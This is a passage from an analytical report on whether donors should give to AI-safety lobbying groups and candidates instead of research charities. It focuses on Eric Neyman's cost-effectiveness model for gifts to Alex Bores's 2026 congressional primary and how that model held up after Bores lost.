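No calculation accompanied that figure. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post, repeated it, but its author admitted not having verified it, so both sources rest on one person's estimate. That estimate also described the opportunities available in a particular month, before Anthropic had given Public First Action anything.

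Neyman judged gifts to Alex Bores to be two to three times as good as any other political gift available in October 2025. Neyman ranked work to build relationships with sitting members of Congress second. Two days later, in *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, Neyman recommended Wiener too but still slightly preferred Bores.

Neyman also compared giving to Bores with giving to charities. Neyman wrote that "the billionaires have it covered" when it comes to technical research, and that a member of Congress who cared about safety might bring in about $50 million a year of government money for it. Neyman guessed that a charity needs $500,000 to $1 million to create one additional career in governance, and that ten such careers would probably do less good than having Bores in Congress.

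The blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to give to Bores on the same day Neyman did. Alexander, one of the eight funders who had not supported the Center for AI Policy, pointed out that a thousand effective altruists giving $7,000 each would supply $7 million of hard money, about as much as anyone can raise for any cause.

*Stop donating to AI safety research* put lobbying groups first. It advised donors to work out what their planned gift to a research charity would cost them after tax, and to give that sum to a 501(c)(4) group instead. Its list included the AI Policy Network, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Public First Action, a conservative populist group called Humans First Action, and ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk and accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more. The author treated candidates and PACs as an option for people who had $20,000 and could accept public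 disclosure.

Jeff Kaufman, a donor who wrote about his giving in June 2026, had taken years to be persuaded of the case for political giving. He gave to Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate known for work on pandemic preparedness, and Flynn lost. Kaufman concluded that donors should check early whether voters like a candidate. He was reassured that Bores had already won election to the state legislature, though Bores went on to lose his primary on 23 June. By June Kaufman had decided to give mainly to politics, and called this "kind of depressing" because it meant moving further from direct help for the world's poorest people.

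The five people who made these recommendations did not reach their views entirely separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had. Neyman and Stein-Perlman belonged to the same small working group, and Stein-Perlman commented on Neyman's post about Bores before it was published. Alexander referred readers to a longer case for Bores, and Kaufman met Neyman before donating.

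### Did donors follow the advice?

Green-Lowe's appeal failed, and the Center closed. The advice about candidates seems to have been more persuasive. *Consider supporting Alex Bores* reports that its author gave Bores the legal maximum after reading an essay on how cost-effective such gifts were. Anthropic employees also gave more to Bores and Wiener than to any other candidates.

Transformer's *$274,451 in individual donations to AI-related political spending organizations* lists a smaller set of gifts, made by company employees, that followed a similar pattern. Wiener received $80,151 and Bores $73,800, together 56% of the total. Manny Rutinel of Colorado was third, with $41,750. He had campaigned for farmed animals, another cause that effective altruists support.

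Bores and Wiener were the politicians best known for writing AI safety bills, so they would have attracted some of this money without any blog posts. According to Transformer, staff at Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours also gave to the two campaigns. This is better evidence that the posts had an effect, because people in those organisations are especially likely to have read them.

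The advice to give to lobbying groups is harder to trace, because these groups rarely name their donors. Public First Action raised far more than any forum post could plausibly have brought in. Axios reports that its organisers attributed the donations to anger at the super PACs that were attacking supporters of AI regulation.

### Four claims behind the advice

The advisers' shared argument depends on four claims:

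- Government decisions make a large difference to how dangerous AI becomes.
- Modest sums can change those decisions.
- Foundations can fill gaps in research funding but not in political funding.
- Individuals are therefore the scarce source of political money.

If all four claims are true, the next dollar an individual gives does more good in politics than in research. Kaufman relied most on the two claims about who can pay. Green-Lowe relied more on what governments can do, and thought advocacy would deserve more money even if foundations could fund it freely.

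### How much do government decisions matter?

A company that releases a dangerous model early keeps the extra profit, while everyone shares the harm if something goes wrong. Green-Lowe argued that research can describe this incentive but only law can change it. *Stop donating to AI safety research* adds that until a law requires a safety technique, companies can ignore it if it costs them money. Neyman guessed that the risk of an existential catastrophe would be about five percentage points lower if the US government generally made wise decisions about AI than if it made unwise ones.

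Green-Lowe made a rough estimate of a law's value. If the law has a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life is worth $1 million, the law is worth $1 trillion. The Center estimated that its own proposals would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. The 0.1% is an assumption, but even if it is a hundred times too high, the law would be worth $10 billion, enough to cover more than nine years of those costs.

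People who worry about AI risk mostly accept that governments matter, but governments can make the risk better or worse. A donor to a lobbying group supports its opinion about which laws are good, and in 2026 people who cared about safety disagreed sharply about which laws those were.

In *The Flood*, an essay written after Bores's defeat, the AI policy writer Leicht describes a dispute over the Great American AI Act. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had drafted the bill, which would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and strengthen CAISI, the government's testing centre. In exchange, it would override many state AI laws. Leicht liked the draft, but the lobbying group ARI opposed it and ran advertisements against Trahan.

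A donor who agrees with Leicht should count that campaign as harm, while one who expects Congress to offer a better deal in a year or two might count it among ARI's best work. Donors can therefore disagree about whether the same donation does good or harm, even if they both think government decisions are extremely important.

### Can modest sums change a decision?

The advisers' favourite evidence was the success of companies that lobbied against regulation. *Stop donating to AI safety research* notes that Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024. The Trump administration then let Nvidia sell more advanced chips to China, and Congress dropped a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers first.

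This is weak evidence about what $5 million can buy. The administration had its own reasons to want a trade deal, and a company whose chips both countries need has influence that no lobbying group could buy. The post also cites California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 after heavy industry lobbying. But the next year California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act, despite industry opposition.

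Political scientists have generally found smaller effects. In 2009 Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues published *Lobbying and Policy Change*, which followed 98 issues that groups lobbied on in Washington. On most of them, policy had not changed four years later. The side defending existing policy had the advantage, and knowing which side had more money did little to help predict the winner.

The status quo's advantage usually works against AI safety groups, because they want new laws, but it helps them when they defend laws that states have already passed. In 2025 a broad alliance, from labour unions to right-wing populists, helped defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. A donor might therefore expect a gift to achieve more by protecting an existing law than by supporting a campaign for a new one.

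Money has a clearer effect on access. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its local supporters. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the group described the supporters as campaign donors rather than constituents. A meeting does not guarantee a vote, but a group needs to get a meeting before it can explain an unfamiliar risk.

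Giving can be worthwhile even if lobbying has small effects. The economist Karam Kang studied energy lobbying and estimated, also in 2016, that spending changed a policy's chance of becoming law only very slightly, but that the average return was over 130% because the policies were worth so much to the companies. By the same reasoning, if a law is worth $1 trillion, as in Green-Lowe's calculation, a $100,000 gift that raises its chance of passing by one in a million is worth $1 million.

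No study could distinguish an effect of one in a million from zero or from a slight harm. So the discouraging studies don't refute the argument for high leverage, but no study can confirm it either. A donor has to rely on a causal story about a particular bill, office or race, and on someone being honest about how speculative that story is.

Years earlier, Alexander had raised a different doubt: if money buys policy so cheaply, why do companies spend so little on politics? Alexander never found a satisfying answer. Americans spent about $5 billion on the 2018 elections and $12 billion on almonds. The oil industry takes in about $500 billion a year, and electing friendly politicians would seem to be worth more than 2% of that.

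One answer is that political contributions have little influence. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere and two colleagues asked almost the same question and reviewed dozens of studies of whether campaign contributions affect votes in Congress. About three quarters of the results showed no significant effect or an effect opposite to the one expected. They concluded that people give mostly because they enjoy taking part in politics.

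Companies may also spend little on politics because each waits for the others to pay. A friendlier law helps every oil company, including those that spent nothing to get it. An altruistic donor has less reason to wait, because they count the benefit to everyone. If this explains much of the low spending, the low spending is weak evidence about how well an AI safety donor's money would work.

By October 2025 Alexander thought the cryptocurrency industry had shown what large political spending could achieve. Its super PAC, Fairshake, raised $260 million for the 2024 elections and spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a critic of the industry who was running for the Senate in California. Porter came third in the primary, and politicians of both parties became friendlier to crypto.

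But Porter might have lost anyway, as Alexander admitted. Fairshake's chosen candidates won 85% of their primaries partly because it supported incumbents who were already safe. And $260 million is a large sum. AIPAC, a pro-Israel group that raised $87 million in the same year, is a closer model for AI safety donors. Alexander attributed much of its influence to its many committed supporters who are rich enough to give the legal maximum.

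On a small budget, the Center for AI Policy persuaded three congressional offices to accept its edits to draft bills. One edit would have given a safety office more power, and another would have protected officials' financial independence. None of the three bills passed, in a Congress that passed very little. Whether a bill passes also depends heavily on luck. Green-Lowe recalled that Congress was seriously considering a Patients' Bill of Rights in the summer of 2001, but dropped it after the attacks of 11 September.

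Small sums can therefore buy meetings and sometimes change the text of a bill. There is much less evidence that they change laws, and most of it comes from industries that spent far more than the AI safety groups had in 2025.

### Judging a lobbyist from outside

A donor who accepts all this still has to find a group that lobbies well. Tristan Williams, who worked at the Center for AI Policy, wrote that nobody really knew what impact it had. The Center reported 406 congressional meetings, 20 events and 14 research papers, but these figures measure how busy its staff were rather than its impact.

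The numbers can also be hard to interpret. Green-Lowe said the Center met most of the staff responsible for AI in the House and Senate about once a quarter. But 406 meetings in two years is about 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 voting members, most of whom have someone covering technology. Perhaps Green-Lowe meant a short list of staff who mattered, but a donor outside Washington could not tell.

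Lobbyists also can't publish their best evidence. Green-Lowe did not name the offices that accepted the Center's edits because that would have broken their trust. A meeting by itself proves little, since a congressional office finds it easier to humour an unwelcome group once or twice than to offend it.

Some signs are more informative and easier to check. Three offices quoted the Center's endorsement in their press releases. Several offices asked it to suggest AI safety measures for defence and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen. An office that comes back for advice probably found the first meeting useful, though it may still ignore the advice.

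Michael Dickens, replying to *Stop donating to AI safety research*, called lobbying opaque and named ControlAI as one of his favourites because it writes at length about what it does. His reason is sensible, but it favours groups that write well over groups that lobby well. Donors with less than $100,000 also can't give to ControlAI.

Funders can instead rely on reputation, but that can mislead them too. Some funders rejected the Center because of what third parties had told them, and Green-Lowe believed they had read too much into one early member's loss of interest. The Center did make hiring mistakes, so the funders may have been right. But if each refusal makes the next funder more cautious, a bad reputation can spread without anyone examining the work again.

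### When more money stops helping

Leicht thinks advocates overrate what extra money can do. In Leicht's account, political spending has two useful thresholds: getting politicians to care about an issue, and getting them elected. To reach the first, a group needs a message that politicians can repeat without losing support. Once a few politicians use that message, spending more on it adds little. The second threshold, winning elections, is much harder to reach.

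Leicht's main evidence is the New York race, in which Alex Bores, a charismatic candidate, lost the primary despite $19 million in support. One defeat is weak evidence for a general rule, especially as Neyman had given Bores only a 20% chance at the start. But Neyman's estimates also show returns falling. In October 2025, Neyman expected a $3,500 gift to win Bores about 12 votes through advertising and similar work. By April, Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) put the figure at about five, mainly because Bores had raised more than expected and outside groups had spent more.

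This and slightly less faith in campaign spending led Neyman to cut the estimated value of a gift by a factor of about 2.5. Dickens examined the original model separately in *Epistemic spot check*. Neyman still thought Bores was the best place to give, because the race was close and the benefits of winning looked larger than before. A donor needs to know how good the alternatives are as well as how crowded the race is, because returns that have fallen a long way can still be higher than those available elsewhere.

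Brennan, who publishes a list of recommended candidates, warns that campaigns also struggle to use unexpected money in their last six weeks, after they have made their plans.

Lobbying groups find it harder to hire people than to raise money. In 2024, Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to recruit one employee and one hour to raise the money for that person's salary for the year. When the Center tried offering lower pay, the applicants had "serious and obvious problems". It had only two lobbyists to cover all of Congress, including about 250 committees and subcommittees.

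Williams counted more than ten programmes that train AI safety researchers and none that train advocates. Leicht also calls talent "a serious bottleneck", and adds that experienced political operatives won't let donors dictate their tactics. Donors who want good staff have to accept some decisions they dislike.

A British reader with five or six years of lobbying experience replied to *Stop donating to AI safety research* that only one or two AI safety lobbying jobs had appeared in the previous six to twelve months. One comment from Britain is weak evidence about Washington, but it suggests that some capable people are waiting for an organisation to hire them. Too few organisations can put a large gift to good use within a year.

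Reliable funding would help groups hire experienced advocates. Green-Lowe pointed out that these advocates often have families and mortgages, so they are less willing than students to take a job that depends on a twelve-month grant. A promise of $100,000 a year for three years may therefore help a group hire a better lobbyist than $300,000 now would.

Green-Lowe wanted donors to enlarge the existing groups, all of which were missing meetings for lack of staff. Leicht wants new groups with different politics, and thinks they must start before AI company employees become rich enough to fund them, because a new group needs time to test its message and earn trust. Leicht advises future donors to announce now what they would like to support. Green-Lowe's advice suited 2025, when the groups were short of resources. Leicht's is better for a donor in late 2026, at least for large gifts, because the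 biggest group already has more money than most lobbyists could usefully spend.

### Who still needed an individual's money in late 2026?

In 2025 Williams guessed that direct advocacy received about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of all spending on AI safety, though the true share could have been anywhere from 1% to 15%. Public First Action says that it alone had raised four times that $20 million by June 2026. In April it had more than $50 million in cash, one of its leaders told Axios.

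Political giving by wealthy individuals and Anthropic in 2026 weakened the claim that foundations leave a gap in politics. Foundations still face the same legal limits, but the claim also depended on nobody else stepping in. The 2026 donations showed that individuals are the main source of political money, but also that this money was no longer scarce everywhere.

The claim about research was too strong from the beginning. Coefficient Giving itself estimated that it was leaving good projects for outside donors to fund, so foundations had not filled every gap among charities. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens called policy and advocacy "much more neglected than technical research", but a donor who agrees can give to an advocacy charity and keep the tax deduction.

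Green-Lowe's comparison with surveyors implies that research is worth little when there are few advocates to use it. Green-Lowe did not draw the further conclusion that research becomes worth more as advocacy grows. A network with $80 million needs someone to work out what an audit law should require and whether a compromise like the Great American AI Act is a good one. Green-Lowe had also complained of "orphaned" policies, ideas that nobody had developed into workable proposals. Developing them is partly research, and a charity can do most of it.

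The two claims about who can pay therefore hold for some gifts and not for others:

| Gift | Could a foundation pay instead? | Were other donors scarce in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research charity | Yes | No |
| Advocacy charity, such as PauseAI US | Yes, but few want to | Often |
| Small lobbying group | Only for its non-political work | Often; depends on the group's budget |
| Public First Action | Only for its non-political work | No, except for money it can use in elections |
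| Super PAC | No | Yes in September, but a few rich donors could change that |
| Well-known AI safety candidate | No | Less than in 2025 |
| Little-known candidate with a good record | No | Yes |

Small lobbying groups remain plausible recipients because a modest gift can pay for a whole job. If a lobbyist costs $150,000 a year, ten donors giving $15,000 each can add a fourth to a group that has three. The same $150,000 would add less than 0.2% to what Public First Action had raised by June. A donor should still ask the group how it would use the money and whom it would hire, since a group that has just received a large grant may have no use for more that year.

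The original argument applies best to hard money, because foundations can't give it and the cap applies even to billionaires. Kaufman's reasoning therefore held up better after the inflow of money than the general case for lobbying groups did. But a candidate can still attract so many donors that one more adds little. If a thousand employees of AI companies each gave the maximum to the same person, the campaign would have $7 million, and the next donor's $7,000 would add a tenth of one per cent.

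That could easily happen after the employees sell their shares in 2027, because the employees have so far favoured the same few candidates. A donor who wants to give where others have not would do better to look for a candidate with a good record on AI and no national reputation.

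## How was the value of a campaign donation calculated, and did the calculation hold up?

In an October 2025 post about Alex Bores, Eric Neyman gave an unusually detailed public calculation of what a political donation could do for AI safety. He estimated how much money would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point, and how much Bores's election would reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Together, the two estimates gave a cost for reducing that risk, which a donor could compare with the cost of reducing it through a charity.

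### The price of one percentage point

New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary takes the seat. Neyman therefore modelled only the primary. An extra vote matters only if the candidate would otherwise lose very narrowly, so the model needs estimates of the chance of a narrow loss and the cost of a vote.

Neyman first used a very simple model to estimate the chance that Bores would lose by less than one percentage point. He assumed that the winner's margin was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, which gives a 1 in 30 chance of a margin below one point. Neyman considered three candidates, so Bores had a two-thirds chance of finishing in the top two, and then an even chance of coming second. Multiplying these gives 1 in 90, or 1.1%.

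A more elaborate model simulated random results around a guess at the vote: 35% for Micah Lasher, a state legislator close to the retiring congressman, 25% for Bores, 15% for the city council member Erik Bottcher and 25% for others. Bores lost by less than one percentage point in 1.45% of the simulations. With about 90,000 voters, 1,000 votes are 1.1 percentage points, so Neyman put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%.

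For the cost of a vote, Neyman assumed that a campaign in an ordinary primary gains one vote for every extra $100 it spends on advertisements and leaflets. Neyman tripled this to $300 because the district is rich, so the campaigns would be well funded, and because television advertising in New York is expensive. The rest is arithmetic:

1. At $300 each, 1,000 extra votes cost $300,000.
2. Those votes would turn a 1.6% chance of narrow defeat into victory, so one percentage point costs $300,000 ÷ 1.6, or about $190,000.
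3. Neyman valued money given on launch day at 2.5 times money given in 2026, because of its effect on endorsers and rivals. That lowers the price to about $75,000.
4. A well-funded Bores might provoke a hostile super PAC to spend more. Neyman took 10% off the value of a gift for this, which raises the price to about $85,000.

For gifts made later in 2025, Neyman used a multiplier of 2 instead of 2.5, which raised the price of adding one percentage point to Bores's chance of winning to $105,000. A donor who gave the legal maximum of $7,000 on launch day would raise that chance by about 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,200.

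Half of that $7,000 was for the general election, and the campaign would have to return it if Bores lost the primary. Neyman thought this made the second $3,500 a bargain. Impressing possible endorsers accounted for 50–60% of an early gift's value, and the second $3,500 would still help do that, but the donor had an 80% chance of getting it back. The donor could therefore expect to lose only $700 for at least half the usual effect.

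### Which inputs were data?

Turnout was the only input based on good data. About 90,000 people voted in the district's Democratic primary in each of 2020, 2022 and 2024, up from 45,000 in 2018 and 17,000 in 2016. Turnout matters because 1,000 votes are a smaller share of a larger total. If turnout doubled, the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes would roughly halve, and the price of a percentage point would double.

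Neyman based the $100 figure for the cost of a vote on intuition and on numbers that experts mentioned casually, and admitted to having no good source for it. The multiplier for early money came from political operatives, who usually say that early money is worth two to four times as much as late money. Neyman sensibly chose the low end because operatives want donors to give early, but nobody had measured the effect. The random draws started from Neyman's guess about vote shares, so they cannot be more reliable than that guess, even though they look more scientific than the simple model.

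The table shows how the launch-day price changes with two of the inputs. The other inputs stay at Neyman's values, and the middle cell is the original estimate before rounding.

| Cost of one extra vote | 0.8% chance of losing by under 1,000 votes | 1.6% chance | 3.2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $56,000 | $28,000 | $14,000 |
| $300 | $167,000 | $83,000 | $42,000 |
| $1,000 | $556,000 | $278,000 | $139,000 |

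The highest price is 40 times the lowest, even though none of the inputs in the table is absurd. Neyman's range was narrower, giving a 50% chance that the true price was between $40,000 and $170,000.

### What would a win be worth?

Neyman multiplied four numbers to estimate how much Bores's election would reduce existential risk:

- **5%** is the difference in risk between wise and unwise government decisions about AI.
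- **10%** is Congress's share of the government's influence on AI.
- **2%** is how much better Congress would be on AI with Bores in it.
- **2** doubles the result, because Bores might later have more influence in another job, such as cabinet secretary.

The product is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. All four numbers are guesses, and the 2% is the easiest to check. An equal share of influence among Congress's 535 voting members would be about 0.19%, so Neyman's 2% assumes Bores would have more than ten times that. This is possible if no other member makes AI safety a priority and colleagues defer to the one who does. Neyman thought such a member might get $1 billion for AI safety into a federal budget. But new members rarely control much legislation, and with an equal share of influence the cut in risk would be about 1 in 50,000.

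The estimate should also compare Bores with the person who would win if he lost, and Neyman's model seems too generous on this point. Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Bores would probably have done more about AI in Congress, because he had a computer science degree and had fought to get the bill through the legislature, but the donors were paying for the difference between two supporters of the same law.

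Some people who worry about AI doubted that the difference was in Bores's favour. A commenter on Neyman's post pointed to statements in which Bores seemed to favour racing to build AI and called safety the "pro-innovation position". The commenter feared Bores would resist a ban on frontier AI development more firmly than an average Democrat. A donor who thinks only a ban would work could therefore put a much lower value on a donation than Neyman did, or even a negative one.

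If raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point costs $85,000, and a certain win would cut the risk by 1 in 5,000, donors pay about $4.25 million to cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. This rate is for small gifts, and nobody claimed that $8.5 million would guarantee a win. Another commenter had seen $100 million proposed as a reasonable price for the same reduction, which would make the gift an excellent buy. But two changes to the assumptions, neither of them extreme, would together push the price above $100 million. If Bores made Congress 0.2% better instead of 2%, the price would be $42.5 million. If a vote also cost $1,000 instead of $300, it would be about $140 million.

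### How the estimate changed before the vote

Bores raised $1.2 million at his launch. A month later, he had a 10.5% chance of winning on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. If he would have had no chance without the launch money, each percentage point cost about $114,000, and it cost more if he would have had some chance anyway. That is above Neyman's figure of $85,000, even though a campaign's first dollars should be its most useful. But people had traded only $48,000 on the race, so the market's odds are weak evidence.

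In November 2025, Michael Dickens rebuilt the model for *Epistemic spot check*, using a program that accepts a range for each input instead of a single number. The model has seven inputs, including turnout, the cost of a vote and the multiplier for early money. Dickens found its structure reasonable and mostly kept Neyman's central values, but thought the inputs were more uncertain. Dickens gave even odds that the price of a percentage point was between $36,000 and $380,000. The top of this range is about 11 times the bottom, compared with about four times for Neyman's.

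Most of this uncertainty came from the cost of a vote. Dickens spent 15 minutes looking for research on it and found two usable numbers. Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi estimated the cost at $145 a vote in a 2007 paper, but their estimate covered general elections from 1990 to 2000. In an experiment, campaign mail changed one vote for every 12 households that received it. Dickens did not believe this result because it would make votes so cheap. Dickens kept the $300 figure, but thought that another 5 to 10 hours of research would produce a more reliable one.

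Dickens also suspected that opponents would spend more in response to donations than Neyman's 10% discount allowed for. Super PACs can advertise for or against particular candidates, but Dickens thought they could not and suggested that this made them less useful to opponents. The discount may therefore need to be even larger than Dickens suspected.

Dickens's check is useful evidence that Neyman's arithmetic was sound. But Dickens accepted most of the inputs as plausible instead of making new estimates, so the check doesn't independently confirm them. It also left out the value of winning, which Dickens considered much harder to estimate.

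In December, Neyman went further and claimed that a gift to Bores that month was about 25 times as good as one to a standard AI safety charity such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks. For donors who care only about preventing AI from taking control from humans, it was about 10 times as good. Neyman did not publish a calculation for either number or a new price for a percentage point, so the October price of $105,000 is the best guide. Gifts made after 31 December would be almost half as effective, because the public would not see them in campaign reports until April. That implies a price of nearly $210,000 per percentage point.

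The gap between 25 and 10 comes from Neyman's unusual view of the future. Neyman put the chance that AI never takes over at 75%, and the chance that the future goes extremely well if it doesn't at only 20%. On these numbers, raising the second chance by one percentage point is worth almost four times as much as raising the first by the same amount (0.75 ÷ 0.20). Neyman thought Bores's competence and integrity would help raise both chances. People disagree about what an extremely good future would be, so a donor who does not share Neyman's idea of one should use the lower number.

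Even 10 is far above the 1.54 that a top earner's cash gift needs to make up for the lost federal tax deduction. If a percentage point cost $380,000, the top of Dickens's range, the 10 would fall to just under 3 and the 25 to about 7. Both would still exceed 1.54, but only the 7 would exceed the 6.15 needed to make up for a three-to-one employer match as well. All these comparisons rely on Neyman's guess about the value of having Bores in Congress, which is more uncertain than the price of a percentage point.

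By April 2026, two months before the election, *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* estimated that $3,500 would bring Bores about five votes and raise his chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. At that rate, each additional vote now cost about $700, and each additional percentage point cost just under $350,000.

| Estimate | When the donor gives | Cost of one percentage point |
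|---|---|---|
| Neyman's October model | Launch day | $85,000 |
| Neyman's October model | Later in 2025 | $105,000 |
| *Epistemic spot check*, November | Later in 2025 | $36,000–$380,000 |
| Neyman, December | January 2026 onwards | Nearly $210,000 |
| *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, April | April 2026 | Just under $350,000 |

Neyman's April price is about four times the launch-day price, mostly because donations no longer earned the early-money bonus, a loss the October model had predicted. The fairer comparison is with that model's price of $190,000 for advertising money. The extra money in the race had cut the value of a donation by a factor of about 2.5, but the race had stayed close, which raised it by a factor of about 1.5. Together these changes would raise the price from $190,000 to a little over $300,000.

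The second $3,500 had lost most of its appeal by then because Bores would not file another quarterly fundraising report before the primary, so volunteering looked better by comparison. Neyman guessed that knocking on doors or phoning strangers would win one vote for every 5 to 10 hours of work, and that talking to acquaintances in the district might win one an hour. At $700 a vote, an hour with strangers was worth about $70 to $140 in donations, and an hour with acquaintances about $700.

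### What research says about money and votes

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In these experiments, researchers typically choose at random which voters a campaign contacts and compare them with the rest. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people long before election day, but that effect tended to fade.

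This result would invalidate Neyman's model if it applied to primaries, but primary voters are easier to persuade, as HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes* notes. Most people in a general election vote for their usual party regardless of advertising. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, and voters may know little about any of them. Neyman's numbers reflect this difference, at $300 a vote for a primary and a guessed $2,500 for a close general election. The research supports a lower figure for primaries, but it does not show whether $300 is right.

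Money does not buy votes at a fixed rate, even in primaries. In New York's 2025 Democratic mayoral primary, Andrew Cuomo spent about $87 per vote and lost to Zohran Mamdani, who spent $19, according to the Washington Examiner's *When money can't buy votes*. These figures are total spending divided by total votes, so they don't show what one more vote would have cost either man, which is the number Neyman needed. They do suggest that a popular candidate with many volunteers can win most of his votes without paying for them.

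Researchers have found a stronger link between early money and winning. Case and Porter, in *Conceptualizing and measuring early campaign fundraising in congressional elections*, show that early fundraising predicts both later fundraising and electoral success. Early totals also seem to affect who stays in the race. Since 2000, an experienced candidate for an open House seat whose first report shows a fifth of the leader's total has had about a 24% chance of dropping out before the primary, up from 7% before 2000. This fits Neyman's claim that a strong launch can discourage rivals.

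But a candidate may raise a lot of money early because people already expect a win. In that case the donations are a sign of strength, and an extra gift from an outsider achieves less. The political scientist Adam Bonica had found that the candidate who raises the most usually wins a contested primary. Yet Carrick Flynn lost in Oregon in 2022 despite a huge financial advantage, including more than $12 million of outside spending in his favour. He got about 19% of the vote to the winner's 38%. By mid-April only 2.5% of his itemised donations had come from within the state, compared with 80% of his main opponent's, so his total was a poor measure of his support among local voters. Money from AI safety donors across the country could mislead people about a candidate in the same way.

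In an experiment before the 2022 primaries, Anderson, Burden and colleagues told some voters which candidates for senator or governor had raised much more money than their rivals (*Information and Perceptions of Electability in Primary Elections*, 2024). Republicans became more likely to think that those candidates could win the general election. Democrats relied more on whether a candidate was moderate, and the researchers found no significant effect on how members of either party planned to vote. Bores was running among Democrats in a district where any Democrat would win the general election, so his fundraising total probably impressed few voters directly. Neyman's argument depends instead on early money influencing unions, politicians and rival candidates, whom the experiment did not study.

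Support from local party networks can matter a great deal. *Appendix to Bawn et al. 2022* (Bawn 2023) describes primaries in which these networks backed a candidate. Of the 25 candidates they backed, 23 won. In one of the two exceptions, party groups had split between two candidates, so one of them had to lose. Networks presumably prefer candidates who are likely to win anyway, so the record overstates the effect of their backing. It is still a reason to doubt an underdog's chances when most of the party establishment supports someone else, as it did in New York. A donor who started from this record would probably have given Bores less than the 30% chance that Neyman gave him in April.

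Experience in office, which had reassured Kaufman about Bores, is a less reliable guide than party support. *No Experience Required* (Porter and Steelman, 2023) reports that nearly half of the experienced candidates in 2018 House races without an incumbent lost to someone who had never held office.

Even the groups paying for advertisements in the New York race could not tell whether the ads worked. In March 2026, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* compared polls from the opposing super PACs. Each side's poll suggested that its own spending was making a difference, and the polls differed on who was ahead.

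### The result in June 2026

Lasher won the primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote, ahead of Bores with 35% and Jack Schlossberg with 11%, according to election-night figures in City & State (2026). If turnout was close to the usual 90,000, Bores lost by about 3,600 votes. At April's price of $700 a vote, he would have needed another $2.5 million to close the gap, or 720 more people giving $3,500 each. The true sum would probably have been higher, since each extra vote tends to cost more than the one before.

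No single gift would have changed the result, as is true in almost every election. In the model, a gift's value came from the small chance that the race would be decided by a few votes, so a gift could be valuable even if it turned out not to change the result.

Bores's loss is very weak evidence against Neyman's estimate. Someone who gave Bores a 20% chance of winning would have put the chance of a loss at 80%, while a sceptic who gave him 5% would have put it at 95%. The loss should therefore make an undecided observer favour the sceptic by only 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. Neyman had also warned in October that Bores was the underdog, and asked people to consider whether a loss would put them off similar donations in future.

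Bores lost to Lasher by less than Neyman had expected. Neyman's central guess was a 10-point loss, and Bores came within four points. A donor who thought Bores had no realistic chance was probably wrong. But Bores may have done well for reasons unrelated to donations. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before a hostile super PAC attacked him, and that the backlash had lifted him to "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. Calvin's group supports AI regulation, so he had an interest in this explanation.

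The result also cannot show how many votes each dollar bought, because nobody knows how many Bores would have received with less money. A result of 35% is consistent with each $3,500 having added a hundred votes or none. It cannot test the claim that his election would have cut existential risk by 1 in 5,000 either, because he never took office. By late June, Fortune had reported that AI companies got very little for their spending across 35 elections, but those results cannot isolate the effect of an extra dollar in any of them.

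### What record of forecasts would test the method?

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Neyman's October forecast of 20% for Bores scores 0.04, and Kalshi's 10.5% in November scores 0.01. In June, Kaufman reported that the forecasting site Manifold had Bores at 42%, which scores 0.18. The most pessimistic forecast always scores best when the candidate loses, so we can learn little from these scores alone.

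The April forecasts make a slightly better test, because they covered all three leading candidates. Neyman gave Lasher 55%, Bores 30% and Schlossberg 15%, while prediction markets gave them about 45%, 30% and 25%. The squared errors add up to 0.32 for Neyman and 0.46 for the markets. Neyman was right to rate Schlossberg lower than the markets did.

A few of Neyman's other public forecasts can also now be checked. Neyman gave Nancy Pelosi a 60% chance of retiring, and she did. Neyman gave Amish Shah, a Democrat who ran for Congress in Arizona in 2024, a 50% chance of winning and later lowered it to 30%, and Shah lost. These forecasts are a respectable start, but far too few to show whether Neyman can reliably tell a 20% chance from a 5% one.

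About 20 races would begin to show whether an adviser's forecasts are accurate. Suppose an adviser recommends 20 underdogs and gives each a 20% chance of winning. If the adviser is right, about four should win, and the probability that fewer than two win is only 7%. If each candidate's true chance is 5%, that probability rises to 74%. The adviser would have to record every forecast before the vote, including those for candidates they didn't recommend, because otherwise people might remember only the successes.

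Neyman's working group has recommended several candidates, so it could already have much of this record. Secrecy matters less once an election is over, and the group could then publish its earlier predictions of each candidate's chance of winning and share of the vote.

The 1.6% chance of a narrow loss needs a different test, because even 100 forecast races would include only one or two such losses. Researchers could count how often the runner-up in past primaries for open House seats lost by less than one point. This would replace one of Neyman's guesses with existing data.

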